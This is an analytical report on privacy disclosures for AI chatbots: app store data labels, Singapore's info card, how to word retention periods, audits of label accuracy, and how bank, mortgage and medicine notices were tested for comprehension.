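Google lets developers mark each type of data as "optional" or "required", depending on whether users can avoid its collection. A chatbot cannot work without chats, so the developer would mark them as required even if users could refuse to have them used for training. Apple lets developers link to a page about privacy choices but does not require it.

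The app stores consider how long data is kept mainly to decide whether an app collects it at all. Apple counts data as collected if the developer stores it in readable form for longer than it needs to answer the request. A chat kept for 72 hours and one kept for five years would therefore get the same entry.

Developers can also state on Google's label that users can request deletion of their data. They may do so if they accept such requests or if they start deleting or anonymizing data within 90 days of collecting it, even if they keep some data to comply with the law or prevent abuse. A chatbot company could therefore make this statement while keeping flagged chats for two years.

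Each app also gets only one label for all its users. Google asks for the sum of an app's practices across every version, region and age group, and Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* has the same rule for free and paid versions. ChatGPT shows ads on its Free and Go plans, so its label would include advertising even for subscribers to its ad-free plans. This is safer than leaving it out, but it hides a difference that could matter to someone choosing a plan.

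Neither Apple's nor Google's app store appears to have added fields for chatbots. Google's form had the same seven purposes in June 2026, and no fields for training, human review or how long data is stored. Apple's list had six purposes in April 2024, and Keswani and colleagues also counted six in 2025.

Apple changed its rules for apps in November 2025. Developers must now disclose where personal data will go when they share it with third parties (Sifaoui, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*, 2025). According to the technology news site TechRound, this includes third-party AI systems, and the app must first get the user's permission. The rule would help someone whose diary app sends entries to another company's model, but it does little for people who type directly into ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs the model itself.

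This kind of permission request can shorten the label on an Android phone, because Google does not count transfers that users have agreed to as sharing. The diary app could then display "No data shared with third parties", which would confuse someone comparing apps before downloading one.

### Singapore's info card

Singapore's voluntary info card fills several of these gaps. IMDA's card covers four areas: what people can use the chatbot for, how reliable and safe it is, how the company uses and protects their data, and how to report problems. Josephine Teo, the minister who launched it, compared it to a medicine label, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026).

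For the data area, IMDA suggests that companies cover:

- which types of data they collect, including any from connected apps
- how they store and protect the data, and for how long
- whether they share it with third parties, and why
- whether they train or fine-tune models on it
- whether users can refuse training, request deletion or export their conversations

The suggested list covers training, retention and the right to refuse training, which are missing from the app stores' forms, but it omits review by the company's own staff. The heading "Who Has Access" covers only third parties, so a company could follow every suggestion without telling users that employees may read their chats. Most of the UK users Malki and colleagues surveyed had never heard of this practice.

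These points are optional. IMDA encourages companies to make at least one "substantive disclosure" in each area, meaning a concrete statement that users can act on. "We take safety seriously" would not count, but "You can delete your conversations in Settings" probably would. A company could meet the minimum for data with that line alone, which might falsely reassure users.

Companies also choose the card's form, order and wording, so it is closer to a checklist for companies than to a label with a fixed layout. It can be a document, a web page or a pop-up. IMDA wants people to be able to compare chatbots, but they can't compare how long two chatbots keep data if one card leaves out the retention period.

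IMDA illustrates the card with an invented general-purpose chatbot, TalkPAL. Five of the sample's ten panels cover safety and reliability, and one covers data practices. This split is reasonable because the card also has to warn parents and people in distress, but a single panel leaves little room for the exceptions that chatbot users tend to miss.

Some of IMDA's design advice fits poorly with the results of experiments on earlier notices. It recommends a summary with sections that open for more detail, but most people who read McDonald and colleagues' layered notices stopped at the first page. It also suggests using a readability formula to check that the text is at secondary-school level. "We may keep some chats longer" would score very well on such a formula, although it does not specify which chats or how much longer. IMDA's advice to be specific would rule out this sentence.

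IMDA based the four areas on interviews with chatbot users in Singapore. Concerns about data were among the most common, including accidental exposure of personal information, targeted advertising and the confidentiality of work. These interviews are good evidence of what people want to know, but the guidelines do not report any test of whether people understand a finished card.

IMDA's advice on updates also suits safety information better than privacy. Its examples of reasons to revise a card are a new model, changed safeguards, new features and unexpected high-risk uses. None of these covers a company that extends storage from 30 days to five years. IMDA's general advice to keep the card accurate would still apply, and the company could catch the change in the yearly review that IMDA suggests. But Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI revised its privacy policy several times a year, so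 a card reviewed yearly could be out of date for months.

Many companies build chatbots on another company's model. An airline might know what it does with its customers' questions but not everything its supplier does with them. IMDA asks such companies to disclose only what is reasonably available to them, for example in the supplier's public documents or their contract with the supplier. That should normally cover retention and training, since a business customer can check the contract for both before signing.

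Xinhua reported that several organizations, including Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, and Singapore Airlines, told IMDA they intended to use the guidelines as a reference over the following 12 months. This is a weaker commitment than publishing a card that covers every suggested point.

### A label for generative AI

Gabrielle Hibbert, a technology policy researcher, proposed another general label, "Simplified Algorithms for User Learning" (SAUL), during a fellowship at New America, a US think tank. The project was meant to help people who are not developers recognize misleading AI content, according to New America's *Gabrielle Hibbert*. That may be why the label covers much more than privacy. Biometric Update's *Transparency needed for risks, privacy policies of generative AI tools, report says* describes its three sections, which cover what the tool does, what harm it could cause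 and how the company protects data.

In interviews Hibbert held while developing the label, 93% of users said they neither read nor understood privacy policies, though 33% had tried to read parts of one. All the artists and teachers asked whether a company would train its model on work they had made with the tool, or pass that work off as its own. An actor worried about someone using their voice without permission. These users had a different concern about training from someone who tells a chatbot about an illness. They wanted to know who would profit from their work, which a line about removing names from chats would not tell them.

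If a label combined privacy with other risks, people could check one label for everything, and a warning about false answers might matter more to many of them than a storage period. But each subject would get less space. The place of privacy on Hibbert's label is uncertain, because the podcast notes from Rubrik Zero Labs, a cybersecurity research group, list the label's three parts as general usage, safety measures and potential risks. Neither account describes a test of whether people understood the label.

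Rubrik Zero Labs also reports Hibbert's idea of keeping labels up to date through APIs, the connections that let programs exchange data. A chatbot company's systems could send a new retention period to every copy of the label on the day it took effect. This would keep labels current, but any mistake in the company's records would appear on them too. The same connection could let a label inside the chatbot show a user's current settings, which a label in an app store cannot do.

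### Trying to write "Kept for 30 days"

Retention shows how much a short label has to leave out. Imagine a chatbot with rules similar to those of the services described earlier. The company stores a chat until the user deletes it, and normally removes it within 30 days after that. It trains on chats unless users turn training off. Someone drafting a label might write "Kept for 30 days", but this would be false in each of these cases:

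- The user has not deleted the chat. The 30 days begin only at deletion, so a chat from three years ago may still be there.
- Training is on. The company makes a copy for training, without the user's account details, and keeps it for up to five years even if the user deletes the original.
- The user has rated an answer. The company keeps a copy of the whole chat for up to five years, even if training is off.
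- Safety software has flagged the chat. The company keeps a copy for up to two years.
- A court has ordered the company to keep chats.

Several of these can be true of one chat, in which case the longest period decides when the last copy goes:

date the last copy goes = the latest of the removal dates that apply

Suppose a user with training off writes a chat on March 1, 2027 and deletes it on March 10. The company should remove it by April 9. If software flagged the chat on March 1, a copy could remain until March 1, 2029. If the user clicked thumbs up on an answer that day, a copy could remain until March 1, 2032.

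Users who expect deletion to undo training might also think that the storage line covered what a model has learned from the chat.

A one-line version can at least correct the starting point:

> Storage: up to 30 days after you delete a chat.

People can read this in a few seconds and compare it with another company's line. But it is false for anyone with training on, including everyone who has never changed the setting. The company could instead follow the app stores' rule and describe the longest case, "up to 5 years after you delete a chat". That would be true for everyone, apart from court orders. But users would no longer see that turning training off can shorten storage, and the service would look the same as one that kept every deleted chat for five years.

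The second version adds the exceptions:

> Storage: We keep a chat until you delete it, then for up to 30 days. We keep a copy for up to 5 years if training is on (it is on unless you turn it off) or if you rate an answer, and for up to 2 years if our safety software flags the chat. A court can make us keep chats longer.

This version is accurate but harder to use. A user who turned training off has to notice that rating an answer has the same effect as leaving it on. Many of McDonald and colleagues' participants failed to make this kind of connection, even with the best format. The longer text also makes services harder to compare, since companies may list different exceptions in a different order.

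The third version is a table that readers can match to their own settings:

| Your situation | How long we may keep a copy after you delete the chat |
|---|---|
| Training is on (the default) | Up to 5 years |
| Training is off | Up to 30 days |
| Training is off, but you rated an answer | Up to 5 years |
| Our safety software flagged the chat | Up to 2 years, or longer if another row applies |
| A court ordered us to keep it | Until the order ends |

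The table combines the rules for the reader, so it should help most with applying them to a particular case. But it doesn't give a quick overview, it takes up much of a phone screen, and readers need to know their settings to use it. They also usually can't tell whether software has flagged a chat. The table has no row for someone who never deletes anything, and other services would need different rows. Gemini, for example, automatically deletes chats after 18 months by default.

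A regulator could require every company to use the same rows and to write "does not apply" where it has no such rule. Zhang and colleagues' results with the grid suggest that stating these absences would help readers. But any practice that even one chatbot company adopted would add a row to every company's label.

A label inside the chatbot could stay short by showing only the row that applies to the user's settings: "Training is on for your account. If you delete this chat, we may keep a copy for up to 5 years." This would not help people still choosing a service, because they have no settings yet.

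### Fixed entries, conditions and notices

A practice can have a fixed entry if it is the same for everyone the label covers. If it depends on something people can check, such as a setting or a plan, the entry has to include that condition. If it depends on a single action or event, people need a notice at that moment, because few will remember a line they read weeks earlier. The table sorts the main practices this way, with possible wording for the imaginary chatbot.

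| Practice | Where it fits | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Training by default | Fixed entry | "We train on your chats unless you turn this off." |
| Staff reading chats for safety | Fixed entry | "Staff may read chats to investigate abuse, whatever your settings." |
| What a model has learned | Fixed entry | "Deleting a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it." |
| Storage after deletion | Entry with a condition | "Up to 30 days with training off; up to 5 years with training on or if you rate an answer." |
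| Staff reading chats to improve answers | Entry with a condition | "Only if training is on or you rate an answer." |
| Advertising | Entry with a condition | "On the Free plan only." |
| Rating an answer | Notice | "If you rate this answer, we may train on the whole chat." |
| Resuming an old chat after allowing training | Notice | "If you continue, we may keep this chat for up to 5 years." |
| A new court order or the sale of the company | Notice | "A court has ordered us to keep deleted chats." |

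The fixed entries stay fixed only if the label covers one kind of account. Training rules can differ for business customers and for users under 18, so a single label for all of them would need a condition even on "We train on your chats". IMDA allows one card for a family of related chatbots if it highlights the main differences. For privacy, separate labels for consumer and business accounts would probably be easier to read.

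The exception that lets a rating override a user's refusal appears in both the entry on storage and a notice. People comparing services need to know that the exception exists, and people about to click thumbs up need a reminder. A notice for every rating would soon become annoying, so the company could show the full explanation the first time and a few words beside the button afterwards. It could also drop the exception, and then it would not need the notice.

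Under data-protection guidelines released alongside the info card, Singapore already requires companies to tell people when they train AI on personal data, unless they have anonymized it, according to the legal news service Singapore Law Watch. The regulator recommends in-app pop-ups or dedicated web pages, but it does not prescribe the wording or placement, or require a notice at the moment of each action. A company could therefore show one pop-up at sign-up, which would not remind users months later that rating an answer affects the whole chat.

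It is harder to decide where to tell users about flagged chats. A notice when the software flags a chat would let the person who asked about a dangerous dose know that the company will keep the conversation for two years. It would also help people who want to misuse the chatbot find out which messages get past the software. IMDA accepts security as a reason to withhold some details. The company could instead state on the label that it keeps flagged chats for up to two years. Users would then know that deletion has limits, but not whether their own chats had been flagged.

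Labels can be more open about court orders. A fixed line on a label in early 2025 could have warned ChatGPT users that a court might make OpenAI keep their deleted chats, though nobody writing it could have known that a judge would soon do so. A notice inside ChatGPT on the day the order took effect would have reached people before they typed something they expected to delete.

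## Whether companies fill in labels correctly

A clearly worded label helps only if the company chooses the entries that match what it does. Most of the evidence on how often companies do this comes from app stores, because researchers can compare the labels of many thousands of apps with the apps themselves.

### The developer's own declaration

Developers write their own store labels. *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (Li, Reiman and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers complete Apple's label in an online form and that Apple publishes the answers immediately, without checking them.

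Google reviews the forms, but its reviews do not make them accurate. For *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues emailed Android developers about odd entries on their labels and analyzed 225 replies. Some developers had repeatedly resubmitted the same form until Google accepted it. One had declared data collection that the app did not do, because Google would not otherwise publish the app. Others had ticked every type of data as a precaution, believing that Google objected only to omissions.

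### Audits of the store labels

In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) checked Apple's labels by running apps and recording what data they sent. They collected 366,685 iPhone apps and drew their sample from those whose code could reach data such as location, or whose label and privacy policy disagreed. Software installed each sampled app on a modified iPhone and tapped through its screens for three minutes. The researchers then compared each app's label with the data that left the phone. To infer why the data was sent, they used a statistical model that relied on clues such as who owned the receiving server.

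The error rate they found does not apply to the whole App Store, because they chose apps that were more likely to have problems. But the software also missed about 39% of the errors in a trial on apps that people had explored by hand, partly because it could not log in to many apps. About 89% of the errors it reported were real.

Khandelwal and colleagues took 15,000 of the most popular Android apps whose labels declared no sharing and searched them for libraries, which are pieces of other companies' code that developers build into their apps. An advertising library strongly suggests that data leaves the phone but does not prove it, and Google's exemption for service providers could cover some analytics.

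Other researchers have compared Google's labels with privacy policies. *See No Evil* (Stopper and Caltrider, 2023), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, graded the 20 most popular free apps and the 20 most popular paid ones. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) and *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) used language models to read the policies of thousands of apps.

| Audit | Store | What the researchers compared the labels with | Apps | Result |
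|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Apple | Data the apps sent | 5,102 | 67% had at least one error |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Google | Third-party code in apps that declared no sharing | 15,000 | 42% contained advertising or analytics code |
| Stopper and Caltrider | Google | Privacy policies | 40 | 40% had major discrepancies |
| Silva and colleagues | Google | Privacy policies | 7,770 games and 1,711 other apps | 53% of the games and 61% of the others had discrepancies |
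| Khatun and Bello | Google | Privacy policies | 6,051 | More than 90% had at least one mismatch |

The rates differ largely because the researchers counted different things. Mozilla's *Data Privacy Labels for Most Top Apps in Google Play Store* reports nearly 80% for the same 40 apps, a figure that must include apps with smaller discrepancies. Khatun and Bello's figure of more than 90% includes apps with a single mismatch among 14 categories of data.

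Khatun and Bello also measured agreement entry by entry. Labels and policies matched on 69% of the entries about sharing, but two documents can match often just because both leave most entries blank. The researchers corrected for this with a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement on sharing, so kappa was only 0.16. For data collection it was 0.31. In 26% of all sharing entries, the policy mentioned something that the label left out, while in only 5% the label mentioned something that the policy left out.

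Google told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that Mozilla had confused policies covering a whole company with labels covering one app. This objection somewhat weakens all three comparisons of labels with policies. Silva and colleagues found that 65% of the games reused a policy. If ten games share a policy and only one uses location, the labels of the other nine will look false even if they are correct. The objection does not apply to Xiao and colleagues' results, because they recorded the data leaving the phone.

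A label can also follow the store's rules and still leave out a lot. When Khatun and Bello examined the ChatGPT Android app in late 2025, its label listed only "Device or other IDs" as shared, while OpenAI's policy described giving personal data to companies that provide hosting, analytics and customer support. Both could be correct, because Google does not count giving data to service providers as sharing.

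In November 2025, OpenAI reported a breach at one of these suppliers, the analytics company Mixpanel. The breach exposed the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, but it did not expose chats or affect ChatGPT users.

### Honest mistakes and old labels

Li and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in a copy of Apple's form for apps they had built. Many thought the labels were useful and wanted to complete them properly, but they still made errors. Like many readers of the labels, they assumed that Apple's terms had their everyday meanings. They also did not know all the data that the libraries in their apps collected, or that some suppliers publish guides on how to declare that data. The study can explain why developers make errors, but 12 participants are too few to show how common each error is.

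The guides can be wrong too. Xiao and colleagues found guides for 18 of the 30 most popular libraries in their sample, and 14 of these were incomplete, incorrect or vague. AppsFlyer, a marketing analytics company, told developers that its library collected only approximate location, but the researchers saw exact coordinates reach its servers. A developer who followed this guide carefully would have published a false label. *Matcha* (2024) describes a tool that scans an app's code and helps the developer fill in Google's form. The tool should be most useful for this kind of mistake.

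Other errors are harder to excuse. Xiao and colleagues found 347 developers who declared data as necessary for "App Functionality" when it was used for advertising, and suggest that some may have done so to deceive users. They also found incorrect labels on 15 apps made with Appy Pie, a service that builds apps for other businesses, and all 15 declared "Data Not Collected".

Labels also go out of date. Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should*, tracked 926,240 apps in Apple's store and found that developers had changed the labels of fewer than 6% in four years. Some of the other labels probably didn't need changing. But even when developers revised a label, it hardly became more consistent with the privacy policy. If a chatbot company updated its label this rarely, the label would soon be wrong, given how often OpenAI revises its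 privacy policy.

The large chatbot companies probably make fewer honest mistakes than a lone app developer, because they write most of their own software and employ privacy lawyers.

### Errors in banks' standard notices

US banks have lawyers, but some of their privacy notices still contain errors. Most banks use the regulators' model notice, which has a fixed layout, so software can read thousands of them. *Are They Actually Any Different?*, by Cranor, Idouchi and colleagues, used this method to compare institutions. A larger 2016 study by Cranor, Leon and Ur examined the notices of 6,191 financial institutions. Some notices contradicted themselves, and others did not let customers limit data sharing where the law required it.

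A fixed format makes some errors easy to find, though it does not ensure that companies' statements are true. For example, software could flag a chatbot label that declares "no training on chats" but also lists a storage period for training copies.

Banks now also have to publish other notices. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, by Xian, Tran and colleagues, covers 2,073 banks that hold 97% of federally insured assets. These banks' websites and apps share data in ways that require further notices and opt-outs, so a customer who reads only the standard form can miss part of what the bank does. A chatbot label would have the same problem if the company's help pages and settings screens gave different information.

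### What outsiders can see of a chatbot

Outsiders can check some of what chatbots do with users' data. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into the websites of 20 chatbots and recorded where the data went. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's address or identifier, which does not reveal the text but lets the recipient recognize the same chat again.

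Three services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what appears on a visitor's screen. Their privacy policies named some outside companies but not Clarity. A label based on those policies would have been wrong, and the researchers could prove it from their own browser. However, seven of the chatbots offered private modes, and in those no outside company received the text or the user's identity.

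This method relies on watching the browser, so it cannot show where data goes after reaching the company's servers. Microsoft's Copilot also uses Clarity, but sends the data through Copilot's own web address. ChatGPT likewise sends analytics data to its own address, in a format associated with outside suppliers.

Xiao and colleagues had the same difficulty with Apple's labels and did not check whether companies linked data to people's identities. Apple's Contacts and News apps both collect a device identifier, and this collection looks the same from the phone, but only the News label says that Apple links the identifier to the user.

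For a chatbot, most of the important entries are of this kind.

| Label entry | What an outsider can see | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with other companies | Data that goes to them directly from the user's device | The company's transfer records and contracts |
| Training on chats | Almost nothing, unless a model repeats a distinctive chat | Records of the data used in each training run |
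| Storage after deletion | The chat disappears from the user's history | A search of the company's storage, including training and safety copies |
| Human review | Nothing | Logs of who opened which chats |

A tester could type a distinctive made-up sentence into a chatbot and later try to get a new model to repeat it. If the model repeats it, the company almost certainly trained on that chat. If it doesn't, the tester learns very little, because models rarely memorize a single chat.

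Comparing the label with the policy does not help much either when the policy is too vague for any label entry to contradict it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of AI companion apps, found it unclear whether the companies could train on users' conversations. Two of the apps' policies allowed the use of data for "any purpose". An earlier audit of ten mental-health chatbot apps, summarized in *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025), found that most had no clear terms on data retention.

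### Inspections, audits and penalties

Automatic checks would cost the least. Khatun and Bello recommend that Google compare each label with the app's privacy policy when the developer submits it, and show users how well the two match. This would catch careless contradictions, but companies could pass by leaving the same data out of both documents. Xiao and colleagues found 2,346 apps whose label and policy agreed but both left out data that the app sent.

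Checking a label's claims about training, retention and human review requires access to the company's systems. An independent auditor could open ordinary accounts without telling the staff who run the service, turn training off, type a unique phrase into a chat and delete the chat. After 30 days, the auditor could search the company's storage and training data for the phrase. This would work even on copies without the user's account details, because they would still contain the phrase. The auditor could use other accounts to test the exceptions, for example by rating an answer before deleting the chat.

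Such an audit covers only the systems the company opens up and the period the auditor examines. The company would also normally choose and pay the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by appointing the auditors or setting the test. Regulators can also inspect companies directly. Under the GDPR, European data-protection authorities can demand information from a company and enter its premises, though they could not do this often for every chatbot.

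The third tool is punishment for false statements. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against companies for deceiving customers about what happens on the companies' own servers. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely, and had misled users about its face-recognition feature. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures, but imposed no fine.

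In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC allegations that it had promised to keep customers' health information private but passed data about them to Facebook and other companies for advertising. The money went to refunds, and Mozilla's *Privacy Not Included* project welcomed the settlement. Part of the case concerned lists of email addresses that BetterHelp itself had uploaded to Facebook. Nobody could have detected those uploads by monitoring the data sent from a customer's phone.

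In both cases the company had made a specific promise that the FTC could compare with its conduct. A label entry such as "Up to 30 days after you delete a chat" would give a regulator the same kind of promise, which is easier to prove false than a policy allowing storage "as long as necessary". But penalising only omissions could encourage companies to over-report, a precaution that Android developers described to Khandelwal and colleagues. A chatbot company could tick every use and the longest storage period, which would protect it from prosecution but make its label of little use to anyone comparing services.

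## How other compulsory notices were tested first

Penalties can push companies to fill in a label honestly, but they cannot make people understand it. Regulators can test understanding before a notice becomes compulsory, while a poor design is still easy to change. US agencies tested privacy notices for banks and mortgage forms this way. Medicines regulators also set a pass mark for their tests. California dropped an icon after researchers found that people misread it.

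### Bank privacy notices

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law, requires banks and other financial companies to tell customers how they share personal information. Federal agencies published sample clauses to show how much detail to give, and many companies copied them. Seven agencies later hired Kleimann Communication Group, a research firm, to develop a clearer notice through interviews and other small-scale research. The firm's prototype had a table that listed the reasons financial companies share data and showed, for each one, whether the bank did so and whether customers could limit it.

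In *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices*, Levy and Hastak (2008) compared the prototype, which used a table, with three alternatives: a version with a bulleted list instead of the table, a notice typical of those banks were sending, and a notice made up of the sample clauses. Interviewers questioned 1,032 adults in shopping malls in five US cities, and each person saw one of the four notices.

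The notices described three invented banks. Mars shared the least data and offered no opt-outs. Neptune offered the most opt-outs but shared the most data, even after a customer had used all of them. Participants read the notices of two banks, chose a bank, explained their choice and answered factual questions. The interviewer then replaced one notice with the third bank's and repeated the questions. Participants could consult the notices throughout.

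Levy and Hastak looked for people who chose the bank that shared less and correctly gave this as their reason. They scored each factual answer as 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if the person did not know. They asked each question twice, so a person's total for a question could range from −2 to 2. The table shows the reasons people gave for their first choice and their average scores on three of the factual questions.

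| Style of notice | Chose the bank that shared less, for that reason | Which bank shares more? | Which bank offers an opt-out? | Which bank shares more after every opt-out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 40.6% | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bulleted list | 21.1% | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Typical existing notice | 12.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Sample clauses | 25.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

People shown the table were more than three times as likely to give a sound reason as people shown the typical notice. Levy and Hastak think this was because the table listed every kind of sharing, including kinds the bank did not do, which gave readers something to compare. Zhang and colleagues' grid for Apple's label later helped readers in a similar way.

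Even so, most people with the table did not give such a reason. On the hardest question, about sharing after using every opt-out, they were wrong slightly more often than right. This question is the closest to what chatbot users need to work out, because readers had to combine the bank's practices with the effect of their own choices.

The table also did worse than the typical notice on whether a bank offered an opt-out. Most of the mistakes were about Mars, which had no opt-outs because it shared so little, and both the wording of the question and the notice contributed to them. The question asked which bank gave people the "opportunity to limit or to opt out", and some participants may have thought that choosing Mars was itself a way to limit sharing. Neither the table nor the bulleted list used the term "opt-out" in its main text, so readers could not correct this misunderstanding.

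Some people seem to have taken a long list of opt-outs as a sign of good privacy. Among those who chose the higher-sharing bank for its larger number of opt-outs, only 17% liked the idea of banks sharing their data with outside companies, compared with 32% of those who chose it for other reasons. Levy and Hastak conclude that many in the first group probably thought they were choosing the bank that shared less.

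Despite these differences, participants rated the four styles about equally easy to read and understand. The shortest notice, made up of the sample clauses, did best when people only had to find out how to contact the bank, with 76% of answers right compared with 58% for the table.

The agencies used the results to revise the table notice. According to Kleimann Communication Group's *Financial Privacy Notice*, they cut it to one double-sided sheet after companies complained about its length, and moved all the critical information, including a mail-in opt-out form, to the first page. The firm tested the notice again and recommended a revised opt-out form in February 2009, and eight agencies issued the final version that November, according to the FTC's *Financial Privacy Rule* page. The agencies discuss public comments on the test data in the Federal Register's *Final Model Privacy Form Under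 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2009).

Financial companies have to send a privacy notice, but they can choose whether to use the model form. Those that use it have a "safe harbor", meaning regulators accept the form as meeting the disclosure rules. This gives companies a reason to use a tested design.

### Mortgage forms

People used to receive two overlapping forms after applying for a US mortgage and two more when they completed the loan. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to combine them. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) describes how the firm and the CFPB developed and tested two replacements, the Loan Estimate and the Closing Disclosure.

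Testing of the CFPB's mortgage forms began with ten rounds of interviews between January 2011 and July 2012, with the designs revised after each round. Five rounds covered the form showing the loan offer, two covered the form showing the final terms, and three covered both together, because borrowers need to check whether the final terms match the offer. The interviewers also spoke to people from the mortgage industry, who would have to explain the forms to customers, and the CFPB posted the designs online.

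In the first two rounds, the team also tried an early Spanish version. Most of its problems came from the translation rather than the layout, so the CFPB waited until the English designs were finished before testing in Spanish again. Kleimann Communication Group reports in an article for technical writers that the team held seven more rounds of interviews in English and Spanish after the main experiment began.

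The CFPB proposed the forms in July 2012 and compared them with the old ones the following spring. The study had 858 participants in 20 locations. About half had bought or refinanced a home in the previous five years, and the others planned to do so within two years. Each person received either the old forms or the new ones, for a fixed-rate or adjustable-rate loan, and some loans had complicated features such as interest-only payments. Participants had about an hour to answer 48 questions, 39 of which the researchers used to measure understanding.

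| Task | Correct with the old forms | Correct with the new forms |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two loan offers | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Understanding one offer | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Comparing an offer with the final terms | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| Understanding the final terms | 42.1% | 68.5% |
| All 39 questions | 59.3% | 76.2% |

The new forms did better for both experienced and inexperienced borrowers, and for both simple and complicated loans. The gains were largest on subjects that the old forms explained poorly. For example, correct answers about the loan amount rose from 44% to 80%, while correct answers about the interest rate rose only from 82% to 87%.

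The results for individual questions also revealed a problem that an average across all 39 would have hidden. The old forms did better on four questions, though the difference was statistically significant only for the one about closing costs, the fees a borrower pays to complete the loan. The CFPB examined the wrong answers, changed the form and tested the new version in another round of interviews before issuing the final rule.

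Kleimann Communication Group had helped design the forms it was testing, so it had an interest in their success. Hastak, who had analyzed the bank experiment, led the analysis, and another company, GfK, collected the data. Kleimann acknowledges that participants worked in a quiet, supervised room and that borrowers may do less well at home when distracted.

The CFPB's standard was that the new forms should be clearly better than the old ones, but it did not decide beforehand how many people had to answer correctly. The new forms met this standard easily, yet people using them still got almost a third of the questions about the final terms wrong. Being better than a bad notice is a fairly low standard, and the bank notice was judged by the same kind of test.

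### Medicines and the 90% rule

Medicines regulators ask whether enough people understand a text, regardless of how much they understood before. In the European Union, companies must consult patients about the leaflet in a medicine's package and send the results to the regulator. The requirement applies to medicines approved since the end of October 2005.

The law does not prescribe a method, but the European Commission described one in a 2009 guideline, republished by the Kosovo Medicines Agency (2025). An interviewer meets participants one at a time, gives each a full-color copy of the leaflet and asks 12 to 15 questions. Participants have to find each answer and, where appropriate, put it into their own words. The interviewer also watches for places where they get lost.

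Several of the guideline's rules are meant to stop companies from making the test too easy. The company has to write down the correct answers first. The questions should use different words from the leaflet, so that people can't just match phrases, and should come in a different order from the information in it. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists cannot take part. The guideline recommends including people who find written information difficult or do not use documents at work, because a leaflet they can use should work for everyone else.

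A leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those who find it can show that they understand it. Someone has to do both to use the information, so the overall pass mark is lower than 90%:

share who find and understand = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, or 81%

The guideline suggests 20 participants and rounds 81% of them, 16.2 people, to 16. The leaflet must reach this mark on every question, so a good result on what the medicine is for cannot make up for a bad one on side effects. The 16 people can be different for each question, however, so a leaflet could pass even if no participant answered everything correctly.

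Twenty people are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to measure understanding precisely. If only 65% of all patients could find and understand a fact, about one in eight random groups of 20 would still include at least 16 people who could. The guideline describes testing as a way to develop the leaflet. Companies normally run a small pilot, test ten people, revise the text if necessary and then test ten more.

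*European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* applied the same pass mark to one of the summaries that the EU publishes to explain its assessments of medicines. At first, only 6 of the 19 points tested passed. The researchers changed the headings, added bullet points, replaced technical words and split long sentences, and then 14 points passed on paper and 16 on screen. People had failed to find some facts because of the layout and to understand others because of the wording, so failures on the two parts of the pass mark called for different changes.

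Regulators still use the 90% rule. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, requires a pilot and at least two rounds of ten people each. It also allows a company to skip a new test if its leaflet is similar enough to one that has already passed, which saves money but relies on the judgment that the differences do not matter.

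A leaflet can pass a user test and still contain poor sentences. *Making leaflets clearer for patients* (Cutts, 2015) examines leaflets from relatives' bathroom cabinets. One told patients to contact their doctor if they noticed low levels of magnesium in their blood, which nobody could notice without a blood test. Another asked them to report a severe fall in their white blood cells. Cutts is a plain-language consultant who sells editing services, gives only a handful of examples, and found much of the wording clear. But a test with 15 questions cannot cover every sentence, so the choice of questions matters as much as the pass mark.

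### A stricter pass mark in the United States

The FDA sometimes requires a similar test for medicines sold without a prescription. Its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises companies to first decide which messages are most important for using the drug safely, such as the dose or who should not take it. The company then sets a target for how many people must understand each message. The target should be higher when a misunderstanding could do more harm, as with a warning about a dangerous interaction.

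The FDA also allows for chance. A company cannot claim success just because the share of correct answers in its sample is above the target. It has to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the uncertainty of testing only some of the public, and the bottom of that range must be above the target. A common approximation for the lower limit is:

lower limit = p − 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

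p is the share of participants who answered correctly and n is the number of participants. Suppose the target is 80% and the company tests 400 people. If 83% answer correctly, the lower limit is about 79% and the label fails. If 84% do, the lower limit is just over 80% and the label passes. With a larger sample, a label can pass with a score closer to the target, so a company with a good label has a reason to test more people.

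The sample should include enough people with limited reading skills for the company to report their results separately. The FDA recommends checking these skills with a short test, because years of schooling are not a reliable guide. Companies that tested mainly graduates would probably get better results. Many studies of privacy labels have relied on well-educated participants.

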